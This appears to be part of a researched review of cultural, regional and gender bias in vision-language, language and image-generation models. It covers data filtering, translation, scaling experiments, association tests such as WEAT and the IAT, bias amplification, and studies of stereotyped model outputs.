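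Translation can also change which pictures get into the training data. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on the best-matching 30 per cent of a web collection. A filter scored the original captions for one model and their English translations for another. Translation gave a picture with a good Swahili caption a better chance of being included. The model with translated captions was more accurate on GeoDE in all six regions, with the largest gain in Africa, at 5.5 per cent, and the next largest in Europe. Europe's gain seems at odds with its loss in Pouget and colleagues' study, but many European captions are not in English, and the two results come from different tests.

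### Keeping the ImageNet score

Few companies would accept a lower ImageNet score when customers and rivals use it to compare models. Pouget and colleagues therefore looked for ways to combine the two kinds of data without training for longer. In the table, "mostly" means five sixths of the training, and "briefly" means the remaining sixth.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
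| Translated only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Mostly translated, then briefly English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Mostly English, then briefly translated | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Five parts English to one part translated, mixed throughout | 46.4% | 70.3% |

The data a model trains on last has a disproportionate effect on its scores. Training on data from the whole world first and on English data afterwards brings the ImageNet score back to almost exactly where it was. The reverse order scores nearly 2 points lower on ImageNet and about the same on landmarks.

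The brief English training erases nearly two thirds of the gain on landmarks, so the fix helps less than it first appears to. The remaining 2.1 points are about 32 of the 1,542 photos in the test. Mixing the data throughout training did slightly better, but it requires training a new model from scratch, while adding a short English stage to an existing model can take less than a twelfth as much training.

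### From 1 billion examples to 100 billion

A dataset 100 times larger contains more pictures even from places that supply very few. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, in all languages and without a quality filter. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, then trained SigLIP models in three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those using the smallest sample went through it 100 times.

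Suppose the full collection contains 1,000 pictures of a local festival. The smallest sample would contain about 10 of them. In either case, a model would process pictures of the festival about 1,000 times, but with the small sample it would process the same 10 pictures about 100 times each. More data should therefore help most with things that are rare on the web.

The table shows the effect of increasing the number of distinct examples from 10 billion to 100 billion. The largest model has about 600 million parameters.

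| Accuracy (%) | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating Dollar Street photos | 24.2 → 27.9 | 35.9 → 41.7 | 40.9 → 46.3 |
| Naming Dollar Street objects | 48.1 → 48.4 | 51.9 → 51.0 | 51.4 → 52.6 |
| Naming GeoDE objects | 91.7 → 91.3 | 94.1 → 95.1 | 95.1 → 95.2 |
| Naming landmarks | 39.0 → 40.6 | 53.6 → 54.3 | 59.9 → 61.2 |
| Naming ImageNet objects | 60.6 → 61.0 | 70.3 → 71.5 | 74.4 → 75.1 |

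Wang and colleagues conclude that this scale matters for cultural diversity even though it adds little on Western tests. Taken together, the gains on their cultural tests were statistically significant, but they came mainly from geo-localisation. Accuracy in locating Dollar Street photos improved by 5 points on average across the three sizes, while accuracy in naming the objects in them improved by 0.2. The gain on ImageNet, the supposedly saturated Western test, was slightly larger than 0.2.

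Longer training would probably not change this much. The team fitted a scaling law to each model's error at nine stages of training. If $x$ is the number of examples processed so far, the law is

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as training continues, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain no matter how long the model trained. For the large model, $\varepsilon$ was about 44 per cent for Dollar Street objects with all three datasets, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for GeoDE. These extrapolations are rough, but an error that barely depends on the amount of data suggests that something else limits the score, and the disputed labels are an obvious candidate.

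Many current systems attach a vision model of this kind to a language model that writes the answers. When Wang and colleagues did this with the medium-sized models, the average score over dozens of tasks was 75.1 with 1 billion training examples, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. More training data brought no consistent general gain, but few of the tasks compare regions, so a regional benefit could have gone unnoticed.

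### Gaps between groups, and associations that stay put

Wang and colleagues also report that scale reduced differences in error between groups. Their detailed results support this better for regions than for incomes. As the collection grew from 1 billion to 100 billion examples, the gap between Africa and Europe on GeoDE fell from 4.7 to 4.4 points for the small model, from 3.2 to 2.8 for the medium one and from 3.6 to 2.7 for the large one. The income gap on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the small model, but rose from 29.7 to 30.4 for the medium one and hardly changed for the large one (32.2 to 32.1).

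The small model's narrower gap between regions on GeoDE overstates its progress, because its accuracy fell in all six regions and fell most in some of those where it did better. The two larger models improved in every region.

Making the model itself bigger had opposite effects on the two tests. These are the results for models trained on the full 100 billion examples, with gaps calculated before rounding:

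| Model | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.0% | 61.0% | 29.0 | 88.8% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| Medium | 33.7% | 64.1% | 30.4 | 93.5% | 96.2% | 2.8 |
| Large | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32.1 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 2.7 |

The large model is 5 percentage points more accurate than the small one on photos from the richest homes, but only 2 points more accurate on photos from the poorest. On GeoDE, the accuracy gap between African and European photos narrows because accuracy for Europe is already so high that Africa has more room to improve. Error rates fall for both regions, but the ratio between them barely changes. In all nine combinations of model size and dataset, the error rate for African photos was between 1.6 and 2 times the rate for European ones.

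Chance could explain most of the change in the income gap. Pouget and colleagues reserved 4,307 Dollar Street photos for testing. If Wang and colleagues used the same photos, each of the four income groups has about 1,080, and the margin of error for a single gap is about 4 points. Comparing models on identical photos removes some of this uncertainty. The 5-point reduction from translated captions is larger than any change here from a hundredfold increase in data.

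Scale had no such effect on gender stereotypes. Given a random ImageNet picture and the labels "male" and "female", the models chose "male" about 85 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues also had the models choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" or "doctor" and "secretary" or "manager", for portraits of men and women. The models trained on 100 billion examples linked gender and occupation as strongly as those trained on 10 billion.

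This is unsurprising because the smaller datasets are random samples of the largest. If nine in ten pictures of nurses show women in one dataset, about nine in ten will in the others. A larger sample adds pictures of things that were nearly absent but keeps the proportions about the same. Scale can therefore help with a coverage gap, at least a little, but it leaves learned associations unchanged.

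### Quality filters

Developers filter web captions because they are often useless ("IMG_2041"). To isolate the effect of filtering, Wang and colleagues trained the medium-sized model separately on three sets of 5 billion image-caption pairs: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on web data in many languages.

| Accuracy (%) | Random English pairs | Selected by CLIP | Selected by the other classifier |
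|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Locating Dollar Street photos | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| GeoDE objects | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |

Filtering with CLIP raised the ImageNet score by less than half a point and lowered the score for locating photos by 10 points. CLIP's training on English captions may explain part of this loss, but English is not the whole problem, because the other classifier was trained on many languages and lowered the landmark score even more. Either kind of filter favours pictures that its own model can easily match with text, which presumably don't include obscure buildings with foreign names.

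Wang and colleagues describe filtering as bad for cultural diversity, but the classifier trained on many languages (last row of the table) produced the best score on Dollar Street objects. Scores rose most for the two middle income groups, by 4.2 and 3.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for the richest homes and only 0.4 for the poorest. Selection by CLIP also had an unexpected benefit, as the resulting model chose "male" for 64 per cent of random pictures, compared with 81 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered English pairs.

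Pouget and colleagues also tested a filter that removed about 60 per cent of their data. After filtering, the model trained on translated captions from all languages still did better than the one trained on English captions on landmarks, Dollar Street and GeoDE, and still did worse on ImageNet. The choice of languages therefore matters with or without a filter. Both models learned from filtered data, so this comparison does not show that the filter was harmless.

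### Giving rare languages more weight

The 100 billion examples come from web pages, 35 per cent of which are in English. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together account for 0.8 per cent, although Hindi alone has hundreds of millions of speakers. Wang and colleagues raised each of these seven languages to 1 per cent of the training examples and filled the other 93 per cent from the original mix.

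For Maori, which began at about 0.001 per cent, this is roughly a thousandfold increase. The full collection has only about a million Maori examples, so the model had to train on each one about 1,000 times. The 1-billion sample has about 10,000, so the model would have had to train on each one about 100,000 times.

The team measured the effect with XM3600, in which a model matches 3,600 pictures with their captions. For the medium-sized model trained on the full collection, average accuracy rose from 25.0 to 29.9 per cent in the seven languages and fell from 54.6 to 54.3 in the others. Results were best in Swahili, where the model found the right caption for 34.2 per cent of the pictures, up from 20.5. In Maori it found the right picture for only 3.8 per cent of captions, up from 0.4, since extra weight cannot make up for missing examples.

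Improving the model's Swahili did not improve its recognition of African objects. On GeoDE, the error rate for African photos rose from 6.6 to 7.5 per cent, while overall accuracy on Dollar Street objects was practically unchanged. The income gap narrowed from 30.4 to 27.8 points, but mostly because accuracy for the richest homes fell by 1.7 points; accuracy for the poorest rose by only 0.9. The gain was again in geo-localisation, where the model's accuracy at identifying the country of a GeoDE photo rose from 42.2 to 46.7 per cent.

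### A newer multilingual model

Google DeepMind applied several of these lessons in a model that other developers can download. For *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) followed Pouget and colleagues' advice to mix English and non-English data, taking 90 per cent of the training pairs from English web pages and 10 per cent from pages in other languages. This is a cautious mixture compared with the unfiltered collection that Wang and colleagues used, in which about two thirds of the pages were not in English.

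Compared with the original SigLIP at the same model size and picture resolution, the newer model was better at guessing the region of a GeoDE photo, with accuracy rising from 36.2 to 44.4 per cent. Its accuracy on Dollar Street objects rose from 52.1 to 55.2 per cent. When the team broke down the results by income and region, however, they found only "very minor benefits, or no benefits". Their conclusion that the model has "more balanced quality across culturally diverse data" is therefore generous, because its overall accuracy improved without becoming noticeably more even across these groups.

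SigLIP 2 was also trained with different methods from its predecessor, so the extra languages may have contributed little to the Dollar Street gain. ImageNet accuracy rose too, by 2 points.

The gender results were very different. The original SigLIP matched about 85.5 per cent of random pictures with "men" rather than "women", compared with 57.3 per cent for SigLIP 2. Tschannen and colleagues had filtered the training data specifically to reduce such imbalances, something more data alone had not done.

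### The leading models of 2026

A December 2026 search of research papers found no Dollar Street or GeoDE results by region for the models leading then. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, and often from smaller or older models from the same companies.

*GeoAgent* (2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, could work out their location by moving through Google Street View. They did better in developed regions than in developing ones. The images of developing regions were newer (a median age of 2.5 years compared with 3.1) and just as sharp, so poor image quality does not explain the gap. The paper attributes it to the models. Streets in some countries may also have fewer clues, such as signs with place names, and a check of image quality would not detect this.

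*MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tests geographical knowledge with written questions instead of photos. In its basic setting, eight of nine models were more accurate on questions about high-income regions than low-income ones, and Gemini 3 Flash had the largest difference, at 5.8 points. When the models could retrieve facts from a database, four were more accurate on high-income regions and five on low-income regions. Retrieval may therefore reduce the effect of gaps in a model's stored knowledge, though how well it works depends on what the database contains.

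In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), which uses science and mathematics questions with pictures, a larger model narrowed the gap between English and six Indian languages but did not close it. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 32-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 4.3 points in the Indian languages and lowered it by 1.0 point in English. About a fifth of the narrowing therefore came from the worse English results.

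Country scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. *ValueGround* (2026), which tests whether models can match pictures with the values common in a country, reports relatively low scores for Mexico, Turkey, India, Brazil and Russia, but some countries' values may be harder to picture. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), GPT-5 answered 94.8 per cent of civil service exam questions from Taiwan correctly and 68.4 per cent of those from India, but the exams differ, and India's may be harder.

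Comparing models on the same country's exam avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6 per cent on the Japanese questions, close to its overall score of 87.0. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 39 points below its own average on the same questions. *EuraGovExam* suggests the cause is trouble processing Japanese documents, which has little to do with knowledge of Japan. A Japanese user who upgraded would still have got a much worse product.

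## How do models learn stereotypes from ordinary human records?

A model can learn stereotypes even when it has plenty of pictures and text from all over the world. More data, for instance, did not weaken SigLIP's links between gender and occupation. Training rewards accurate prediction, and which people do which jobs is often predictable. Suppose the next pronoun is "she" in 90 of every 100 sentences about a nurse, and "he" in the other 10. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.33. A model that treats the two pronouns as equally likely has a loss of 0.69, more than twice as high. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.9.

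A language model needs imbalances of this kind because, as Waters and Honenberger point out, its embeddings record which words occur together. It learns to associate nurses with women in the same way that it learns to associate them with hospitals.

### The Implicit Association Test

The usual way to look for such links in a model comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998, participants use two keys to sort words that appear on a screen. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are much faster with the first pairing, and psychologists take the difference as a sign that flowers and pleasantness are linked in memory. Participants don't have to state an opinion, so they have less chance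 to give the answer they think they should.

The flower test, with 32 participants, found a difference of 1.35 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. In a version with 26 participants that used first names common among white or Black Americans, participants paired the white names more easily with pleasant words (effect size 1.17).

### The same test for words

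Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction times with distances between words. They used GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text. Each embedding has 300 numbers, according to Narayanan's plain-language account of the work, *Language necessarily contains human biases* (Princeton CITP). Science published the final version in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, without "necessarily" in the title.

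Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, with two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For each target word $w$, it takes the average cosine similarity to the words in $A$ and subtracts the average similarity to those in $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

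$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Here is a small example with invented similarities, in which $X$ contains two words about careers and $Y$ two about family:

| Target word | Average similarity to "he" and "man" | Average similarity to "she" and "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
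| salary | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| wedding | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| home | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

The career words average 0.06 and the family words −0.06, a gap of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.068, so $d$ is 1.77, close to its maximum of 2.

A program checks whether chance could explain a result by dividing the same target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the original one. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even the most extreme division has a one in six chance of coming up at random. The real flower test had 25 flowers and 25 insects, which can be divided in about 126 trillion ways.

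A high effect size $d$ means that the two sets of words hardly overlap, but the link itself may still be slight. If all four differences in the table were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.77, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

| Finding | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
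| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The direction is the same each time, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the numbers in the two columns are not comparable, because the IAT measures individuals, whereas an embedding combines the writing of everyone whose text went into it. They also had to drop some of the African American names that were too rare in the web text, which made the stereotype harder to test for.

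*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the word test measures explicit and implicit bias together. The objection is reasonable, because people state some of their prejudices openly in writing and the formula doesn't separate those sentences from the rest. The test also finds only the biases its designers think to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think to test for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that finds groups and their associations automatically.

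### A century of text, and pictures without labels

If embeddings absorb associations from text, they should change when the text does. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) tested this by tracking stereotypes in the United States through the 20th and 21st centuries, using embeddings trained on a hundred years of text. Some stereotypes about women and ethnic groups weakened over time, while others grew stronger. A model trained mostly on old books would therefore learn different stereotypes from one trained on recent news.

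Pictures carry associations too, even without captions. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two models trained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. They used the formula above with pictures, such as a photo of a flower or an office, in place of words. They found eight of the 15 biases that earlier research had documented, and some of the eight were about race and gender. The other seven tests had only a few pictures each, so they could easily have missed a real association, just as four words are too few in the example above.

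These models learned to associate men with offices without any captions or labels. Steed and Caliskan attribute such associations to the way people appear in web pictures, and cite earlier findings that men appear more often with ties and suits, and women with flowers in casual settings. For models that also learn from text, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) likewise traces associations to the pretraining data.

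### How a model exaggerates a skew

A model's output can be more skewed than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used imSitu, a collection of photos labelled with an activity and the person doing it. They kept 212 activities that people perform, shown in about 60,000 photos. For each activity they counted the men and women and calculated the proportion of men:

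$$b = \frac{c(\text{activity}, \text{man})}{c(\text{activity}, \text{man}) + c(\text{activity}, \text{woman})}$$

In the training photos of cooking, 33 per cent of the cooks were men. (Women were therefore about twice as common as men, although the abstract describes cooking in the training set as "over 33% more likely" to involve women.) When the trained model labelled new photos, it labelled only 16 per cent of the cooks as men. For "serving", the proportion of men fell from 40 to 12 per cent.

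Cooking and serving are extreme cases. The average amplification was 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points in a second experiment with objects from COCO. More than half of the activities showed no amplification. Amplification was strongest, averaging 7.2 points, for activities that were already heavily skewed.

A model can produce this effect just by giving its best guess every time. Suppose there are 200 photos of cooking, 66 of men and 134 of women, and the cook's gender is clear in half of each group. The model labels the 100 clear photos correctly. Each of the other 100 is more likely to show a woman, so the model labels them all "woman". It therefore labels 33 of the 200 photos "man", or 16.5 per cent, almost exactly the proportion that Zhao and colleagues observed.

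Those guesses produce 33 mistakes. If the model labelled a random third of the unclear photos "man", it would get the overall proportion of men about right but make about 44 mistakes. As with the white dress, neglecting the smaller group gives the lower average error. The model's probabilities need not be skewed. If it gave each unclear photo a 33 per cent chance of showing a man, those probabilities would add up to the correct number of men, and the exaggeration would appear only when the model had to choose one label for each photo.

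The real model scored activities and people together, and gender was probably visible in more than half of the photos. If so, the link it learned between cooking and women must sometimes have outweighed what the picture showed.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a correction that adjusts the model's predictions across a whole set of photos until the proportion of men in each activity is close to that in the training data. It removed about 40 per cent of the average amplification for activities, though for cooking the proportion of men rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. Even if the correction had worked perfectly, the predictions would only have matched the training data, in which two thirds of cooks were women. Whether matching that data is the right goal depends partly on how well pictures reflect the world.

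### Do online pictures match the census?

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared the gender of people in Google Images with official statistics. They collected the top 100 pictures for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to record the gender of the faces. Their scale runs from −1 (all faces female) through 0 (balanced) to 1 (all male).

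The team could match 685 occupations to US labour statistics for 2019. Across these occupations, men averaged about 54 per cent in the official figures (a score of 0.08) and 57.5 per cent in the pictures (0.15), so the pictures exaggerated the male majority by only a few percentage points on average. Text from Google News scored 0, which is neutral. That score is harder to interpret because it comes from word embeddings, on a scale stretched to put the most female and most male categories at the two ends. Other ways of setting the scale gave similar results.

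Pictures also affect what people believe. In an experiment with 423 Americans, those who searched for images of occupations ended up with stronger gender associations than those who searched for written descriptions. A photo of a doctor usually conveys gender, which a sentence such as "the doctor administered the test" can leave out.

Age provides a clearer test, because US census data shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from five platforms. In sales, for instance, women were older than men in the census but younger in Google Images. The comparison is fairly coarse, since the census gives age and gender together only for whole industries, not single occupations.

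Some of the pictures accurately record an unequal industry. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger in real age than male ones, which probably reflects casting. A model trained on those pictures would still learn to associate women with youth.

Text also links men with older age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. In June 2024, the team gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, applicants' names and had it write 34,560 résumés. For the same occupations, it made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them 0.9 years less experience.

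ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. It favoured older applicants, slightly more so if they were men. The effect implies that being 30 years older would raise a man's score by about 1.2 points more than a woman's. It also scored young women above young men. Because ChatGPT had invented these résumés itself, the experience missing from the women's résumés is probably the more worrying result. A woman who asked a chatbot to draft her résumé might get one that undersold her.

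### Is a model biased if the statistics are true?

Many learned associations are roughly correct. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that embeddings that linked Black names with unpleasant words also contained accurate information about the proportion of women in different occupations. They use "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind. They argue that prejudice differs from other bias only in its consequences, so no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society in question.

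There are good reasons to keep accurate associations. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2024) suggests that a model should probably link yoga with women more than with men, because more women do it, at least in the West. A model also needs to have learned that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women to answer questions about history. Researchers who measure stereotypes in models do not necessarily want to erase them all, since a model without any might be unable to recognise one.

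The same statistic can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to another, which weakens the argument from accuracy. If 60 per cent of workers in an occupation are men, a model that reports this figure is right. If someone asks for ten pictures of people in that job, six men and four women would be a defensible answer. But if users ask for one picture at a time and always get a man, the model no longer matches the statistics, for the same reason that Zhao and colleagues' model found too few male cooks. And if a woman applies for the job, an employer can learn about her experience from her résumé, but not from the 60 per cent figure.

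In Waters and Honenberger's terms, a model that matched the census exactly would have no error bias but might still have inequality bias. The proportion of women in an occupation differs between countries and changes over time, so a model that matched one American census would be inaccurate in many other places. Present proportions may also result from past exclusion, as in Johnson's example of the program that learned from the records of mostly male mathematicians.

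The sources that models learn from do not always match the statistics, as the age gap in Google Images shows. Anyone who defends a model by saying it reflects society therefore needs evidence that it does.

In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan suggested treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which are acceptable. This seems better than trying to erase every association, but each use requires a separate decision, and someone then has to make the model follow it. Jessica doubts that current methods can reliably make a model follow such decisions. Fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct a model's behaviour, changes its responses to certain kinds of prompt, but the old associations may return when a prompt is different enough.

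### Models that reject stereotypes when asked

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, tested up to May 2024. On a standard test, GPT-4 looked almost free of bias. When a question gave too little information to answer, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough to keep a job, GPT-4 said so 98 per cent of the time.

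The team then gave the models a written version of the IAT. A prompt listed words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order, and the model had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score combines the proportion of Julia's words that are about family with the proportion of Ben's that are about careers:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia}, \text{family})}{N(\text{Julia}, \text{all})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben}, \text{career})}{N(\text{Ben}, \text{all})} - 1$$

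A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means a complete split. In one version with school subjects, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" with the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score of 1. The eight models together showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

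In a second test, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. The models refused to answer only about a fifth of the decision prompts.

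Both tests force a choice, which can make a slight preference look like a strong one. If a model finds Julia only a little more suitable for the wedding workshop, it may give her that workshop nearly every time. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it agreed that a female student should study science in 91 per cent of cases and humanities in 100 per cent. These answers are much less skewed than its choices between two people. But employers usually choose between applicants, so the forced choice is closer to some real uses than the single question is.

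Training a model to reject offensive statements may therefore leave its underlying associations largely intact. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that methods for removing explicit bias may not affect implicit bias. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports little research on reducing implicit bias.

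### Do association tests predict behaviour?

An association matters much less if it never affects what a person or model does. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for such an effect in people is mixed. They agree with a 2019 review of IAT research, led by Benedek Kurdi, that results vary too much for a single answer, and that researchers should ask under what conditions associations correlate with behaviour. Choosing between two people seems to be one such condition.

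Early work on embeddings measured associations between words and did not test behaviour. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described one result as a replication of an experiment in which employers were 50 per cent more likely to invite applicants with white-sounding names to an interview. But they measured whether those names were closer to pleasant words, and assumed that this corresponded to an invitation. Several later studies, which Bai and colleagues cite, found little connection between biases in embeddings and the behaviour of systems built on them.

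Bai and colleagues' own test predicted GPT-4's decisions better than scores based on embeddings did. When GPT-4's association score rose by one point, from no preference to a complete split, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. If those odds had started at one to one, the chance of such a decision would rise from 50 to about 73 per cent.

This result has several weaknesses, though. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the list it had just written, with "Julia" next to "wedding", may have influenced its choice of who should lead the wedding workshop. The embeddings came from a different OpenAI model, so it is less surprising that they predicted GPT-4's decisions poorly. The two tests also gave different results for some groups. In the word test, for example, the models showed no negative association with Asian or Hispanic names, yet GPT-4 recommended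 people with those names for lower-status jobs, which an employer who ran only the word test would have missed.

A model may also acquire a bias after training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can develop new social biases while they explore their options. Suppose a system hires people from two towns whose residents are equally able. If the first person hired from one town happens to do badly, the system may stop hiring there and never get the evidence that would correct its mistake. An association test on the training data would not reveal this kind of bias.

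### Animal stories with almost no females

Instead of relying on association tests, researchers can examine the output that people use. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six language models continue a story in up to three sentences. In each story, an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and the prompt gives no hint of its gender. The team generated 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal and used the pronouns to classify the main character's gender. For comparison, 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online magazine, had completed a nearly identical story. The last column below is calculated from the others.

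| | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

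Across all six models, 513 stories had a female main character and 9,673 had a male one, a ratio of about 1 to 19. More than half of the female main characters were cats. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026), a news report on the study, mentions an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones. The models' stories were far more skewed than those books.

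Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. However, the people completed only the river story. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of characters were female, which makes the difference a little under fivefold. Male characters, at 31.6 per cent, were also less common in these stories than in people's. The people were readers of one magazine and may not be typical storytellers, and three sentences may not represent a whole children's book.

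The team varied each model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, and the results hardly changed. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word about as often as its learned probability implies, so the skew must lie in the probabilities themselves. It probably doesn't come from the habit of always giving the likeliest answer, though that habit could explain the missing male cooks. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases, and that this has removed female characters while leaving many male ones. They can't check this because most of the developers keep their training methods secret.

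The comparison between models gives only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that neutral wording can make the bias worse. Of the six models, OLMo 3 used neutral wording most often, and when it did use a gendered pronoun, its proportion of females was close to that of the human readers. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording least often and made nearly all of its gendered characters male. Neutral wording and the tendency to make characters male therefore seem partly separate, so if a developer made GPT-5.1 use "it" less often, the model might just make more of the bears male.

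## What do image generators add when they depict a culture?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt and has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. If the prompt is only "a bride", the model has to supply the dress, the guests and the country, and it may fall back on a Western default such as a white dress. If the prompt names a place, the model may instead crowd the picture with that place's best-known symbols, for example by putting an Indian bride in front of the Taj Mahal. These failures need different corrections, because adding local symbols to every picture would remove the default but spread the stereotypes.

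### When the prompt names no place

Participants in the spring 2025 workshops for *Back to the Communities* asked Google's Gemini app for a "standard breakfast" and almost always got bacon and eggs. Most objected. Some accepted that a vague request needs a default, and asked only that it not always be Western.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures made with and without a country in the prompt. It covered five open models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and six countries: China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers grouped the pictures into clusters by their CLIP embeddings, then compared how each set of pictures was spread across the clusters. The pictures with no country in the prompt were most similar to the American ones, scoring 0.892 out of 1, the highest of any pair. The Chinese and Korean pictures were almost as similar to each other (0.888),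 so a high score does not mean that two sets of pictures are interchangeable.

The technical report *Boogu-Image-0.1* (July 2026) describes the Boogu team's attempt to remove such a default from its open model, which accepts prompts in Chinese and English. The team began pretraining with public image collections, including DataComp, in which American, British and Canadian pictures are heavily over-represented. It later fine-tuned the model on a large, high-quality Chinese dataset, but the model still tended to draw Western faces, clothes and streets.

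One of the team's prompts asked for a street photo of an elderly scavenger with a bin and a traffic light, without naming a country. Both the Chinese and English versions produced mostly Western-looking people and streets. The team concludes that pretraining establishes these associations and that fine-tuning "only scratches the surface".

The report shows sample pictures but no counts, so it is unclear how strong the default was or how much the Chinese data had weakened it. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. Fine-tuning can work in other settings. When Richards and colleagues retrained one layer of a classifier on Dollar Street photos, the regional gap shrank by about two thirds.

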